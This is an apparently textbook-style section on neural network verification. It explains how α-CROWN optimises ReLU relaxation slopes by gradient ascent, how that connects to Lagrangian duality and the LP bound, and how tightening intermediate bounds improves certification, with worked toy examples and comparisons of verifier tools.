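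| Iteration | Slopes, η = 0.25 | Bound | Slopes, η = 0.4 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | -1.2 | 1 | -1.2 |
| 1 | 0.75 | -0.7 | 0.6 | -0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | -0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 | -0.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The smaller step reaches the true minimum of 0.3 after three iterations and stays there because the gradient is then zero. This is partly luck, since the distance from 1 to 0.25 is exactly three steps. The larger step jumps back and forth over the best slope. With that step, a verifier that returned the last bound would certify Score A if it stopped after four iterations, but not after three. Keeping the best bound found so far gives 0.2 at either stopping point.

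Shrinking the steps brings the slopes closer to the optimum. If η starts at 0.4 and halves after each iteration, the slopes become 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and the bound rises to -0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.3. But the steps can shrink too fast. If η starts at 0.2 and halves each time, the slopes move by less than 0.4 in total, so they stay above 0.6 and the bound stays below -0.4.

### Why stopping early is safe

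The search keeps every slope between 0 and 1, and any such slopes give a valid bound. A bad step size, an inaccurate gradient or an early stop can therefore loosen the bound but not invalidate it. Some linear-programming solvers lack this guarantee because they move through feasible points of the minimisation, where the current value is at or above the LP bound. If such a solver stops early, its value may exceed the network's true minimum and so not be a valid lower bound.

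The verifier must clip the slopes before it computes the next bound, or the result may not be a valid lower bound. For Score C, the bound is −0.11 − 0.08·max(α1, α2), so lowering both slopes always raises it. With clipping, the search ends at α1 = α2 = 0 with a bound of −0.11. Without clipping, the slopes would keep falling, and at −3 the formula would give 0.13, which is above Score C's true minimum of 0.05. The formula fails there because the line −3z lies above the ReLU for negative z.

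### Starting values

The search usually starts from the slopes of a single CROWN pass and then adjusts them. This is the default listed in *Bound Options*, the settings page for auto_LiRPA, which is the Python library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN. According to that page, the adaptive rule sets the lower slope to 1 when the chord's slope is greater than 1. But the chord's slope for an unstable neuron, u/(u − l), is always below 1, so the threshold should be one half, which is equivalent to comparing u with |l|.

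The library can also start from equal slopes, all zeros or all ones. On Score A, equal slopes and zero slopes both start at -0.2 and reach 0.3 in one step of 0.25, while the adaptive rule takes three steps. The adaptive rule is still a sensible default because it gives better results than equal slopes on trained networks. Starting from it also ensures that the final bound is no worse than CROWN's, provided the search includes the starting bound among the values it compares.

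### Optimiser and step size

Plain gradient ascent is slow when the gradient is small. At α1 = α2 = 1, the gradient for Score C is (-0.04, -0.04), 25 times smaller than for Score A. With η = 0.25, each slope falls by 0.01 per iteration and needs 100 iterations to reach zero. By default, auto_LiRPA uses Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by an estimate of the gradient's typical size. Adam's first update changes each parameter by about the step size, however small the gradient, so a step size of 0.5 takes the slopes for Score C from 1 to about 0.5 in one iteration.

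That step size of 0.5 is the library's default, and it shrinks by 2% after every iteration. It is large for a parameter that ranges only from 0 to 1. On Score A, with Adam's usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, the bound takes the successive values -1.2, -0.2, -0.18, -0.2, -0.10 and 0.20. The averaged gradient keeps lowering the slopes after they have passed 0.25, and they reach zero before rising again.

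Other defaults use smaller steps. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the reference page for running α,β-CROWN from MATLAB, lists a step size of 0.1 and 100 iterations for the first bound, though the defaults can vary with the algorithm. GenBaB's *ml4acopf/config.yaml*, a settings file for networks that plan power flow in electricity grids, has a longer schedule.

| Use | Initial step | Factor per iteration | Iterations |
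|---|---|---|---|
| Library default (auto_LiRPA) | 0.5 | 0.98 | set by the user |
| First bound (MathWorks) | 0.1 | 0.98 | 100 |
| During branch and bound (MathWorks) | 0.01 | 0.98 | 50 |
| Power-flow networks (GenBaB) | 0.2 | 0.99 | 200 |

MathWorks recommends a decay factor closer to 1, such as 0.99, for longer runs. A factor of 0.99 over 200 iterations leaves the last step size at about 13.5% of the first, the same as a factor of 0.98 over 100. LeCates and Wu tested both Luna and auto_LiRPA for 20 iterations from a step size of 0.5. With the library's default factor, the twentieth step size is still 0.34, which is large enough to jump past a good slope, so it matters which iterate the tool returns.

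Short schedules make sense when the verifier has many related problems to bound. *Fast and Complete* used 100 steps for the initial bound but only 10 for each subproblem during branch and bound, and ended early if the bound became positive or stopped improving. A MathWorks example for aircraft collision-avoidance networks uses plain CROWN as its main bounding method and runs α-CROWN for only 10 iterations.

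By default, auto_LiRPA does not stop when the bound becomes positive, because its stopping test always returns false unless the user supplies another. It can stop after 10 iterations without improvement. It returns the best bounds it has stored, but to save time it starts storing them only in the second half of the run. A run that peaks early and then declines can therefore return less than the highest value it reached.

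### Separate slopes for separate bounds

Suppose Scores A and C were margins against two rival classes and had to share slopes. Maximising the sum of their bounds would set both slopes to 0.25, because Score A's bound is much more sensitive to them. Score C's bound would then be -0.13 instead of -0.11. This loss is small, but a similar one could prevent certification when a bound is close to zero.

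Separate slopes also make it easy to optimise many bounds together. auto_LiRPA adds all the bounds in a batch and differentiates the sum. If no two bounds share a slope, the derivative of the sum with respect to any slope is the derivative of the bound that uses it, so one differentiation gives the gradient of every rival's bound. Differentiating only the smallest bound would update only the worst rival's slopes.

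Luna optimises its separate slopes for upper bounds in a second run of the same loop. A robustness proof needs only lower bounds on the margins, so users can skip the second run. They need both runs when they want the full range of possible outputs, for example to find which states a controlled vehicle could reach.

### Time and batching

Each iteration of α-CROWN runs a bounding pass and then backpropagates through it, so the total computation grows in proportion to the number of iterations.

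The amount of computation also depends on whether the verifier recomputes the hidden neurons' bounds at every iteration. Le and colleagues' loop does, using a separate back-substitution from each layer. For L layers, this takes L(L + 1)/2 layer steps per iteration, compared with L for the output alone. With five layers, that is 15 steps instead of 5. By default, auto_LiRPA keeps the hidden bounds fixed and optimises only the last layer's.

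Even with these repeated passes, *Fast and Complete* reports that the bounding step is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear programme. The speed comes from graphics processors, which can carry out the same matrix products for many images, rivals or subproblems at once. In the paper's test on a small image classifier with 3,172 ReLUs, bounding up to 400 subproblems together cut the average time per property from 94 to 12 seconds on the easiest set of properties, with optimised slopes in both cases.

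By default, the MathWorks verifier handles at most 32 target labels at a time, so a 100-class network needs four groups to cover the 99 other classes. Before optimising, the verifier can also drop the classes that plain CROWN has already ruled out, but this option is off by default.

### How Luna is built

Luna combines these pieces in a complete program, and LeCates and Wu document several choices that descriptions of α-CROWN usually leave unspecified. Luna reads a network and a property in the standard file formats of verification competitions. It turns the network into a graph, built on the Torch machine-learning library, with one node per operation. Each node has one routine that carries intervals forward and another that carries coefficients backward. Luna adds the property as a final linear layer, so back-substitution handles it exactly.

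Luna first propagates intervals through the whole graph to identify the unstable neurons. It then runs back-substitution from the hidden layers to tighten their bounds, except where the interval bounds are already exact. The interval bounds of a first linear layer are always exact, so Score A would need no extra pass. The last back-substitution starts from the output.

The first full analysis uses CROWN's slopes and computes no gradients. Luna creates a slope only when a pass first reaches an unstable neuron, and indexes it by the node it belongs to and the node where the pass began. A neuron can therefore have one slope for the output bound and others for the bounds of later hidden layers. The output's gradient adjusts all of these slopes.

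In every later iteration, Luna discards the old coefficients and repeats the analysis with the current slopes. The loss is minus the sum of the output lower bounds. Torch differentiates this loss, a single optimiser updates all the slopes, and Luna clips them to [0, 1] and reduces the step size.

The program has about 20,000 lines of C++, and users can run it from the command line, C++ or Python. A verifier written in C++ can link to it without starting a Python interpreter. The published version optimises slopes only for ReLU and uses CROWN's fixed lines for sigmoid. In LeCates and Wu's tests, it was faster on average than auto_LiRPA, with bounds of similar tightness.

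### When the bound stays negative

Oscillation is the easiest problem to recognise. The bound rises and falls from one iteration to the next, as it did between -0.4 and 0.2 on Score A, while the best stored value hardly changes. Using a smaller step size or reducing it faster usually fixes this.

A plateau below zero is harder to interpret. Score B's bound is -0.5 at every iteration because no slope appears in it. Score C levels off at -0.11, the best value its slopes allow. More iterations cannot help in either case, and the verifier needs a different kind of tightening. But a bound can also level off because the steps have become too small or the search has reached a local optimum. Trying a larger step or different starting slopes helps tell these cases apart. LeCates and Wu found that Luna and auto_LiRPA ended with different bounds on some collision-avoidance properties, even with the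 same step size and number of iterations. They attributed this to different local optima.

Slopes that stay at 0 or 1 are often correct. The best value of both slopes for Score C is 0, and gradient ascent raises a neuron's slope towards 1 when the neuron is on at the worst input. A slope can also stay at its limit because its gradient is temporarily zero. For example, suppose Score A starts at α1 = 1 and α2 = 0, with a step size of 0.25. The worst input is (-1, -1), where the second neuron's pre-activation is 0, so the first step changes only α1, which falls to 0.5. The second step takes both slopes to 0.25. In deeper networks, zero slopes in a later layer can reduce an earlier neuron's coefficient to zero, and the gradient of that neuron's slope is then zero until the later slopes change.

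Running out of memory stops the computation. The slopes for the output bound take little space. A network with 3,172 ReLUs needs at most 1.3 million of them per rival for a batch of 400 subproblems, or about 5 megabytes. The number is much larger if each hidden neuron's bounds have their own slopes for the layers before it. The same network has hidden layers of 2,048, 1,024 and 100 ReLUs, so the lower bounds of its hidden neurons could need up to 2.4 million slopes per subproblem, or about 3.8 gigabytes for the batch, and the upper bounds could need as many again. Differentiation takes more memory because it has to store intermediate results from the bounding pass.

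A smaller batch saves memory without loosening the bounds, but it takes longer. auto_LiRPA can also make all the hidden neurons in a layer share one set of slopes, which loosens the bounds slightly. MathWorks lists an option to turn off optimisation for chosen operations, such as exponentials.

Splitting the work across several processors reduces some of the memory each one needs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tested two ways of doing this on a pair of graphics processors. Splitting both the weights and the back-substitution coefficients roughly halved peak memory, from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor, on a network with one very wide hidden layer. In deeper networks, this method had to use interval propagation for some hidden bounds, and on a six-layer network one output bound changed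 by 792. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds identical to the last bit and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. But during branch and bound with α-CROWN, the slopes took up more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights did not remove the main bottleneck.

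## What the best slopes can reach: the link to Lagrangian duality

With fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the LP bound, which is the exact optimum of the linear programme built from the triangles. α-CROWN can therefore match a linear-programming solver's bound without running the solver, but it cannot exceed that bound by changing the slopes alone. The proof uses Lagrangian duality, a standard way of bounding a constrained minimum from below.

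### Multipliers and weak duality

Suppose the task is to minimise f(v) over a simple set V, subject to constraints g_i(v) ≥ 0 that make the problem hard. Lagrange's method drops the constraints and subtracts them from the objective instead, each with a non-negative weight λ_i called a multiplier. The minimum that remains depends on the multipliers and defines the dual function:

D(λ) = minimum over v in V of ( f(v) − Σ λ_i·g_i(v) ).

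Every value of D is a lower bound on the constrained minimum. At a point that satisfies the constraints, each g_i is at least 0, so subtracting the terms cannot raise the objective. The new minimum is also taken over points that violate the constraints, which cannot raise it either. This property is called weak duality, and it holds even if the original problem is non-convex. It also holds for equality constraints g_i(v) = 0, whose multipliers can have either sign because the subtracted terms are zero at every allowed point.

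The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make D as high as possible. For each fixed v, the expression in the brackets is linear in λ. D is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so an uphill search cannot get stuck at a lower one. If the highest value of D equals the constrained minimum, the problem has strong duality.

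### Score A as a dual problem

Replacing h3 by x1 + 1 turns Score A into h1 + h2 − 0.5·x1 + 0.3. Its linear programme minimises this expression over the square, with h1 and h2 confined to their triangles. Give the constraint h1 ≥ 0 the multiplier θ1 and the constraint h1 ≥ x1 + x2 the multiplier γ1. Do the same for h2 with θ2 and γ2, and set the multipliers of the two chords to zero. After collecting terms, the expression to minimise is

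(1 − θ1 − γ1)·h1 + (1 − θ2 − γ2)·h2 + (γ1 + γ2 − 0.5)·x1 + (γ1 − γ2)·x2 + 0.3.

Nothing confines h1 and h2 any longer, so the minimum is minus infinity unless their coefficients are zero. The useful multipliers therefore satisfy θ1 + γ1 = 1 and θ2 + γ2 = 1. Only x1 and x2 are then left, and the minimum over the square is

D = 0.3 − |γ1 + γ2 − 0.5| − |γ1 − γ2|.

Back-substitution gave this formula for Score A, with α in place of γ. Its maximum is 0.3, reached at γ1 = γ2 = 0.25, which makes θ1 = θ2 = 0.75. The multipliers 0.75 and 0.25 are the weights that combined the two inequalities of the hand proof into one.

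### A slope is a share of a multiplier

The same steps work for any ReLU network, one layer at a time from the output. Take an unstable neuron whose value h has the coefficient c when the calculation reaches its layer. Let θ, γ and λ be the multipliers on h ≥ 0, on h ≥ z and on the chord, and write s for the chord's slope, u/(u − l). The terms that involve this neuron are

c·h − θ·h − γ·(h − z) − λ·(s(z − l) − h).

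Since h is free, its total coefficient c − θ − γ + λ must be zero. The remaining terms are (γ − λs)·z + λsl.

A neuron never needs a positive multiplier on the chord and on a lower constraint at once, as long as its pre-activation stays between l and u. Salman and colleagues prove this by noting that the upper limit is never below the lower limit on that interval. An equal weight on both therefore subtracts a gap that is zero or positive, and removing it cannot lower the bound. That leaves two cases:

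| Coefficient | On h ≥ 0 | On h ≥ z | On the chord | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c ≥ 0 | (1 − α)c | αc | 0 | αc·z |
| c < 0 | 0 | 0 | −c | c·u(z − l)/(u − l) |

When c is positive, θ and γ must add up to c, and α is the share of c that goes to h ≥ z. In this notation, Wang and colleagues write α = γ/(θ + γ). The last column contains the same expressions that back-substitution uses for an unstable neuron. A stable neuron is described by an equation, so its multiplier can have either sign and takes the value that cancels the neuron's coefficient.

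The rest is ordinary back-substitution, and the same table applies to the coefficients in each earlier layer. Back-substitution with slopes α therefore computes the dual function at one set of multipliers. Weak duality then gives a second proof that every slope from 0 to 1 is valid.

The fixed rules also determine the multipliers, since each sets the share α in advance. On Score A, the adaptive rule gives h ≥ z a share of 1 for both neurons, whereas the best share is a quarter.

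### Reaching the LP bound

Linear programmes have strong duality whenever they have a finite optimum, so some set of multipliers gives the LP bound. Wang and colleagues conclude that, for fixed intermediate bounds,

maximum over α in [0, 1]^N of g(α) = LP bound.

Their theorem also covers neurons that branch and bound has split, which add multipliers of their own.

All three scores confirm the equality. For each, there is a point that satisfies every inequality of the relaxation and has the same value as the bound from the best slopes:

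| Output | True minimum | Best slopes | A relaxed point with that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.3 | 0.3 | x = (0, 0), h1 = h2 = 0 |
| Score B | 0.5 | -0.5 | x = (1, 0), h1 = h2 = 1.5 |
| Score C | 0.05 | -0.11 | x = (-1, 0), h1 = h2 = 0, with 0.96 in place of ReLU(y) |

The LP bound is at least the value given by any choice of slopes and at most the value of any relaxed point. If two such values agree, both equal the LP bound, and no other slopes can give a better bound. So when the search over slopes stops improving, finding a relaxed point with the same value shows that the search has reached the limit of the relaxation.

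The relaxed point also explains the values of the slopes. At an optimum, a constraint can have a positive multiplier only if it holds with equality. If a slope is strictly between 0 and 1, both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z have positive multipliers, so h = 0 and h = z, and the neuron's pre-activation z is 0. Both unstable neurons of Score A have pre-activation 0 at the centre of the square. For Score C, the pre-activations at (-1, 0) are -1, so only h ≥ 0 has a positive multiplier and the slopes are 0.

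Wang and colleagues state the equality for any fixed intermediate bounds, but it also requires the relaxation of the earlier layers to imply each l and u. Bounds from interval propagation and back-substitution meet this condition, but bounds from an exact solver may not. An example is the output −ReLU(y − 1), where y is Score A. The true range of y − 1 is [-0.7, 0.8], but the triangles of h1 and h2 allow values up to 1.8. If an exact solver supplies l = -0.7 and u = 0.8, the linear programme gives a bound of -0.8. Back-substitution gives about -1.33, and that bound contains no slope to optimise.

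The difference arises because h ≥ z and the chord together force z ≤ u. The linear programme uses this limit by giving both constraints positive multipliers, which back-substitution never does. The situation can occur in practice, since Wang and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, an exact method, to compute some hidden bounds of their small fully connected networks.

### Strong duality for other activations

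With a sigmoid layer, the tightest convex relaxation is no longer a linear programme, so strong duality needs a separate proof. The standard proof uses Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies every non-linear inequality strictly. Relaxed networks can fail this condition. Salman and colleagues give the example of a neuron with zero weights, a constant of -1 and loose intermediate bounds of [-1, 1]. Its pre-activation is always -1, where the upper and lower limits on h are both 0, so h cannot lie strictly between them.

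They prove strong duality without this condition, requiring only that the functions bounding each activation from above and below have limited steepness between l and u. The proof loosens every constraint slightly and tracks the effect through the network. Each layer magnifies the effect by at most a constant factor, so the optimum falls at most in proportion to the loosening. Strong duality could fail here only if an arbitrarily small loosening made the optimum drop disproportionately, which this bound rules out.

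The theorem applies to any convex relaxation of this layer-by-layer kind. Its dual can match the relaxation's optimum but never exceed it.

### Two starting points for the dual

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018), Wong and Kolter took the dual of the triangle linear programme and rewrote it as a backward pass through the network, fast enough to use during training. Salman and colleagues show that this pass solves the dual greedily. It works from the output towards the input and picks the multipliers that are best for the current layer's term, without considering the layers still to come. With equal slopes, it gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin, and with the adaptive rule, the same as CROWN. Replacing neurons by lines and deriving the dual therefore led to the same computation.

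*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) keeps the original network's exact equation h = ReLU(z). It puts a separate multiplier on each of these equations and on each linear equation z = W h_previous + b. The method gives upper bounds on the largest violation of a property, and reversing the signs turns these into lower bounds on the margin.

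With the equations in the objective, the minimisation separates into small independent pieces:

- The input minimises a linear function over the perturbation set.
- Each hidden value h goes to whichever end of its interval has the lower cost.
- Each pre-activation z minimises a linear term plus a multiple of ReLU(z) between l and u. This function has straight pieces, so it is enough to check z = l, z = 0 and z = u.

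The last piece is a non-convex problem, but it has only one variable and can be solved exactly. Sigmoid and tanh also have closed-form solutions, and max pooling needs a one-dimensional search. The input set only has to allow fast minimisation of linear functions, so constraints such as "change at most k pixels" are allowed.

Since this dual keeps the true ReLU, it might seem able to give tighter bounds than the dual of the triangles. Score B is a test, because its LP bound is -0.5 and its true minimum is 0.5. Put a multiplier of -0.5 on each of the equations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The expression to minimise becomes

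2.5 − x1 + (0.5·z1 − ReLU(z1)) + (0.5·z2 − ReLU(z2)).

Each bracket is 0 at z = 0 and −1 at both z = −2 and z = 2. The smallest value of −x1 is −1, so the total is 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This is the LP bound again, and no other multipliers give a higher bound.

### Why keeping the true ReLU gains nothing

For fixed multipliers, each neuron's term in the Lagrangian is a linear function of the pair (z, h). The exact equation restricts this pair to the graph of the ReLU, which is a bent line. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region containing it. For the bent line between l and u, that region is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which correspond to the three values of z to check. The duals of the true network and the relaxed one are therefore equal for every choice of multipliers, once the relaxed problem's lower and upper multipliers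 are merged into a single signed one.

In Score B, the corners (-2, 0) and (2, 2) have equal cost. Mixing them with weights 1/4 and 3/4 gives z = 1 and h = 1.5, the values of both neurons at the relaxed point in the table above. Such a mixture has the same cost as a real activation, so the dual function does not distinguish between them.

Dvijotham and colleagues proved the equivalence for ReLU networks. Salman and colleagues extended it to other activations with the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, which implies that a function and its convex envelope still have the same minimum when the same linear term is added to both. Together with strong duality, this means that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, its dual, and the dual of the original network's verification problem all have the same optimal value. Salman and colleagues call this common limit a convex relaxation barrier and measured it on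 trained networks.

The theorem requires that each pre-activation range over its own interval and that no two outputs of a non-linear layer share an input. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh satisfy the second requirement because they act on one neuron at a time. Max pooling satisfies it only if its windows do not overlap. Under these conditions, the convex region for a whole layer is the combination of the regions for its neurons, so treating the layer as a unit does not give a tighter relaxation.

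The loss in Score B comes from using a separate interval for each pre-activation. Over the square, the actual pre-activations satisfy |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, so z1 and z2 never both equal 2. If the minimisation included this constraint, h1 + h2 would be at most 2, and multipliers of zero would give the true minimum of 0.5. Separate intervals make each neuron's problem trivial to solve, but they omit the constraint that links the neurons.

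### Splitting the network into blocks

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same optimum as Dvijotham and colleagues with fewer multipliers. The method starts from the relaxed problem and makes two copies of every hidden pre-activation. Copy A is the output of the linear layer before it, and copy B is the input to the activation after it. This splits the network into blocks. One contains the input and the first linear layer, and each of the others contains a relaxed activation layer and the linear layer that follows it. The only constraints between blocks are the equations z_A = z_B, and the multipliers apply to these equations.

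Each block has a closed-form solution. The input block again minimises a linear function over the perturbation set. In the other blocks, the solution for each unstable neuron is the corner of its triangle where the objective is lowest. These computations use the same operations as forward and backward passes through a network, so they run well on graphics processors and can exploit convolutional layers.

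Supergradient ascent, which is gradient ascent for concave functions with kinks, improves the multipliers. The supergradient for a neuron is the difference between the values of its two copies in the current solution. If the copies agree, the neuron's multiplier does not change; otherwise, the update increases the penalty on their disagreement.

Bunel and colleagues show how to turn any solution of the dual from Dvijotham and colleagues into a solution of their own decomposition, by keeping the multipliers on the linear equations and discarding those on the activations. They prove that, for ReLU networks, the resulting bound is at least as high. The two duals give equal bounds at convergence, so the decomposition's only advantage is that it reaches a good bound sooner. Any choice of slopes also corresponds to a setting of the decomposition's multipliers that gives the same bound, which lets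 Bunel and colleagues start their search from Wong and Kolter's solution.

### Comparing the algorithms

| Route | Variables to optimise | Work per evaluation | Bound as a function of the variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | at most one per unstable neuron | one backward pass | concave with one hidden layer, but not in general |
| Dual of the original network | about two per hidden neuron | best endpoint or kink for each value | concave |
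| Decomposition | one per hidden neuron | best corner of each triangle | concave |

All three methods give a valid bound whenever they stop. For a network with 3,172 ReLUs, the first optimises at most 3,172 slopes (fewer if many neurons are stable), the second roughly 6,300 multipliers, and the third 3,172 multipliers.

Bunel and colleagues compared the two concave formulations on a photograph classifier, choosing iteration counts so that both methods took the same average time. Decomposition gave consistently tighter bounds than the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues. Evaluating the dual's final multipliers in the decomposition also tightened the dual's bounds, as the theorem predicts, but optimising in the decomposition from the start gave tighter bounds still.

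They also tested a proximal method, which adds a quadratic penalty for disagreement between the copies. With this penalty, the optimal step size for the inner steps has a closed form, though the user still has to choose the penalty's strength. Each iteration takes longer than one of supergradient ascent, but in the same total time the proximal method gave slightly tighter bounds on average.

The differences persisted when each method supplied the bounds for a complete verifier with a time limit of one hour. The table gives the average time per property and the share of properties that timed out, on three image classifiers:

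| Bounding method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming solver | 1,589 s, 10.6% | 2,912 s, 50.7% | 3,007 s, 54.0% |
| Dual of the original network | 427 s, 6.5% | 1,049 s, 20.0% | 509 s, 9.6% |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 377 s, 5.8% | 920 s, 18.0% | 390 s, 7.2% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 369 s, 5.8% | 891 s, 18.0% | 385 s, 6.8% |

The solver ran on one CPU core and handled one subproblem at a time, while the dual methods ran on a GPU in batches of 200 or 300. Much of the speed gap between them therefore comes from the hardware each can use. The dual methods all used the same hardware, so the 12 to 23% time saving from supergradient ascent on the decomposition is a fairer measure of how much the better formulation helps.

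Wang and colleagues remark that decomposition needs many iterations to converge, even though its dual objective is concave. A likely reason is that each block depends only on the multipliers at its two ends, so a change near the output takes one iteration per layer to affect the input. By contrast, a single pass of back-substitution carries the effect of every slope through the whole network.

For activations with curved relaxations, Salman and colleagues recommend solving the dual of the original network's optimisation problem. The relaxed problem may have constraints with no simple formula, whereas this dual's multipliers are unconstrained and its objective is often simple.

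### Concave in the multipliers, but not in the slopes

The multipliers on an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient are αc and (1 − α)c. In the last hidden layer, c is fixed by the output weights. In earlier layers, c depends on the slopes of later layers, so the multipliers contain products of slopes. Wang and colleagues write the path back from the output of a three-layer network as W3 D2 W2 D1, where D1 and D2 hold the slopes of the two hidden layers. With one hidden layer there are no such products, so the bound is concave in the slopes, like the formula for Score A, but with two or more hidden layers it may not be concave.

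A second hidden layer on top of Score A makes the difference visible. Let the output be ReLU(y) − 0.1, which has a true minimum of 0.2. As in Score C, ReLU(y) is unstable, but its coefficient is now positive, so it has a slope of its own, α_y. Keeping α1 = α2, the certified bound is

α_y·(0.3 − |2·α1 − 0.5|) − 0.1.

At α_y = 1 and α1 = 0.25 the bound is 0.2, and at α_y = 0 and α1 = 1 it is -0.1. A concave function would be at least 0.05 halfway between these points, but the bound there is -0.325, which is lower than at either point.

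The point α_y = 0, α1 = 1 is also a local maximum. Raising α_y slightly lowers the bound, because the bracket is negative at α1 = 1. Changing α1 has no effect, because it is multiplied by α_y, which is zero. A gradient search can get stuck at a point like this. Starting from the adaptive rule's slopes, which are all 1, a step size of 1 takes every slope to 0 in one iteration. The bound is then -0.1, and the search stays there because the only non-zero gradient would push α_y below its minimum of 0. With a step size of 0.25, the bound becomes positive after five iterations.

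The same problem has no trap when the variables are the multipliers. Write γ_y for the multiplier on ReLU(y) ≥ y, with γ1 and γ2 as before. The bound is

0.3·γ_y − |γ1 + γ2 − 0.5·γ_y| − |γ1 − γ2| − 0.1,

where γ1 and γ2 are between 0 and γ_y, and γ_y is at most 1. This function is concave. Every choice of slopes with α_y = 0 corresponds to the single point where all three multipliers are zero. From there, raising γ_y by a small amount t and the other two by t/4 immediately raises the bound by 0.3t. To make the same move, the slopes would first have to bring α1 and α2 close to 0.25, which changes nothing in the bound while α_y is 0.

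If the intermediate bounds are fixed and satisfy the condition for reaching the LP bound, a local maximum in the slopes can be lower than that bound only when some unstable neuron has a coefficient of zero. When all these coefficients are non-zero, a small change in the multipliers corresponds to a small change in the slopes, so a local maximum in the slopes is also a local maximum of the dual. Because the dual is concave, that maximum is global. A different starting point is therefore worth trying mainly when slopes in later layers have gone to zero.

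Dvijotham and colleagues criticised Wong and Kolter's backward pass because it makes the optimisation non-convex, and offered their own dual to avoid this. α-CROWN's optimisation is also non-convex, but in return it has fewer variables and produces a first bound faster. LeCates and Wu observed that Luna and auto_LiRPA sometimes reach different local optima, which is weak evidence about how much non-convexity loosens the bounds. Luna also adjusts the slopes behind its hidden neurons' bounds, so its l and u change during the search. Wang and colleagues point out that optimising these bounds jointly with the output is also non-convex. The resulting bound can exceed the LP bound for the original l and u, because each new set of intermediate bounds defines a different linear programme.

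## Tightening the bounds on hidden neurons at the same time

The LP bound is a ceiling only while the intermediate bounds stay fixed, and a verifier can tighten those too. It usually finds l and u for a hidden neuron by back-substitution, treating the neuron's pre-activation as the network's output. This calculation has its own slopes, one for each unstable neuron in the earlier layers that needs a lower line. Choosing them well raises l or lowers u, which shrinks the neuron's triangle. If l rises to 0 or u falls to 0, the neuron becomes stable and the triangle disappears. Smaller triangles in one layer give tighter bounds in the next.

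A linear-programming solver cannot tighten the bounds l and u on hidden neurons while it minimises the output. The chord h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) is linear in z and h only because l and u are known numbers, and *Fast and Complete* explains that treating them as variables makes the problem non-linear. A solver can still tighten the bounds in separate programmes, as Ehlers did, but each programme treats the earlier bounds as fixed. α-CROWN computes l and u within a differentiable calculation, so the gradient of the final bound can pass through them to the slopes that produced them.

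### Score C reaches its true minimum

Interval propagation placed y between -0.2 and 4.8, which gave Score C an LP bound of -0.11. Back-substitution improves the upper limit. Both unstable neurons have positive coefficients in y, so an upper bound uses their chords:

y ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 − 0.5·x1 + 0.3 = 0.5·x1 + 2.3.

The largest value over the square is 2.8, at x1 = 1. For the lower limit, equal slopes of 0.5 give y ≥ 0.5·x1 + 0.3, whose smallest value is -0.2. The limits on y are now [-0.2, 2.8], and the chord above ReLU(y) is (14/15)·(y + 0.2). Inserting it into Score C gives

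Score C ≥ (1/15)·(h1 + h2) + (7/15)·x1 + 23/60.

Both h1 and h2 are at least 0, so the right-hand side is smallest at x1 = -1, where it equals −7/15 + 23/60 = −1/12, or about -0.083. The point x = (-1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 0 satisfies every inequality of the relaxation and attains this value. So −1/12 is the exact LP bound for these limits, and no slopes for the output can improve on it.

The slopes for y's lower limit can. Finding that limit is the same problem as bounding Score A, where slopes of 0.25 gave the exact minimum of 0.3. With l = 0.3 the neuron is always on, so ReLU(y) = y and

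Score C = h1 + h2 − (h1 + h2 − 0.5·x1 + 0.3) + 0.85 = 0.5·x1 + 0.55.

The terms in h1 and h2 cancel completely. The minimum over the square is 0.05, which is the true minimum.

| Limits on y | Source of the limits | Slope of the chord above ReLU(y) | LP bound on Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| [-0.2, 4.8] | interval propagation | 0.96 | -0.11 |
| [-0.2, 2.8] | back-substitution, equal slopes | 0.933 | -0.083 |
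| [0.3, 2.8] | back-substitution, optimised slopes | not needed | 0.05 |

A joint search finds this without anyone deciding in advance that y matters. Suppose the search starts with the output's slopes at 0 and y's slopes at 0.5. Raising l by a small amount raises the bound on Score C by about 0.62 times as much. Lowering only one of y's slopes leaves l at -0.2, but lowering both by the same small amount raises l by twice that amount. Automatic differentiation assigns half of this effect to each slope, so the gradient for each is about -0.62. One step of size 0.25 takes both slopes to 0.34, which raises l to 0.11 and the bound to 0.05. The gradient for these slopes is then zero, since raising l further no longer changes the bound. The search did not need the best slopes for y, because the bound on Score C becomes positive once l is above about -0.07, while the neuron is still unstable.

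The upper limit on y stays at 2.8, although y's true maximum is 1.8, because that limit uses only chords, which have no adjustable slope. Score B also gains nothing from the joint search, because all its hidden neurons are in the first layer, where interval limits are already exact.

### Past the first LP bound in 200 iterations

*Fast and Complete* tracked this effect on a trained network. It first computed the intermediate bounds with slopes from a fixed rule and used them to build a linear programme, whose optimum was much higher than the bound from the same fixed slopes. Gradient ascent then adjusted the slopes for 200 iterations, recomputing the intermediate bounds as it went, and its bound quickly overtook that optimum. A second linear programme, built from the optimised intermediate bounds, gave a slightly higher bound than gradient ascent's.

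With the final limits held fixed, the best slopes would match the second programme, so the remaining gap comes from slopes that are not yet the best for the output. One likely cause is that this version of the method used the same slopes for the output and for the limits on all the hidden neurons, so the output's slopes were partly a compromise.

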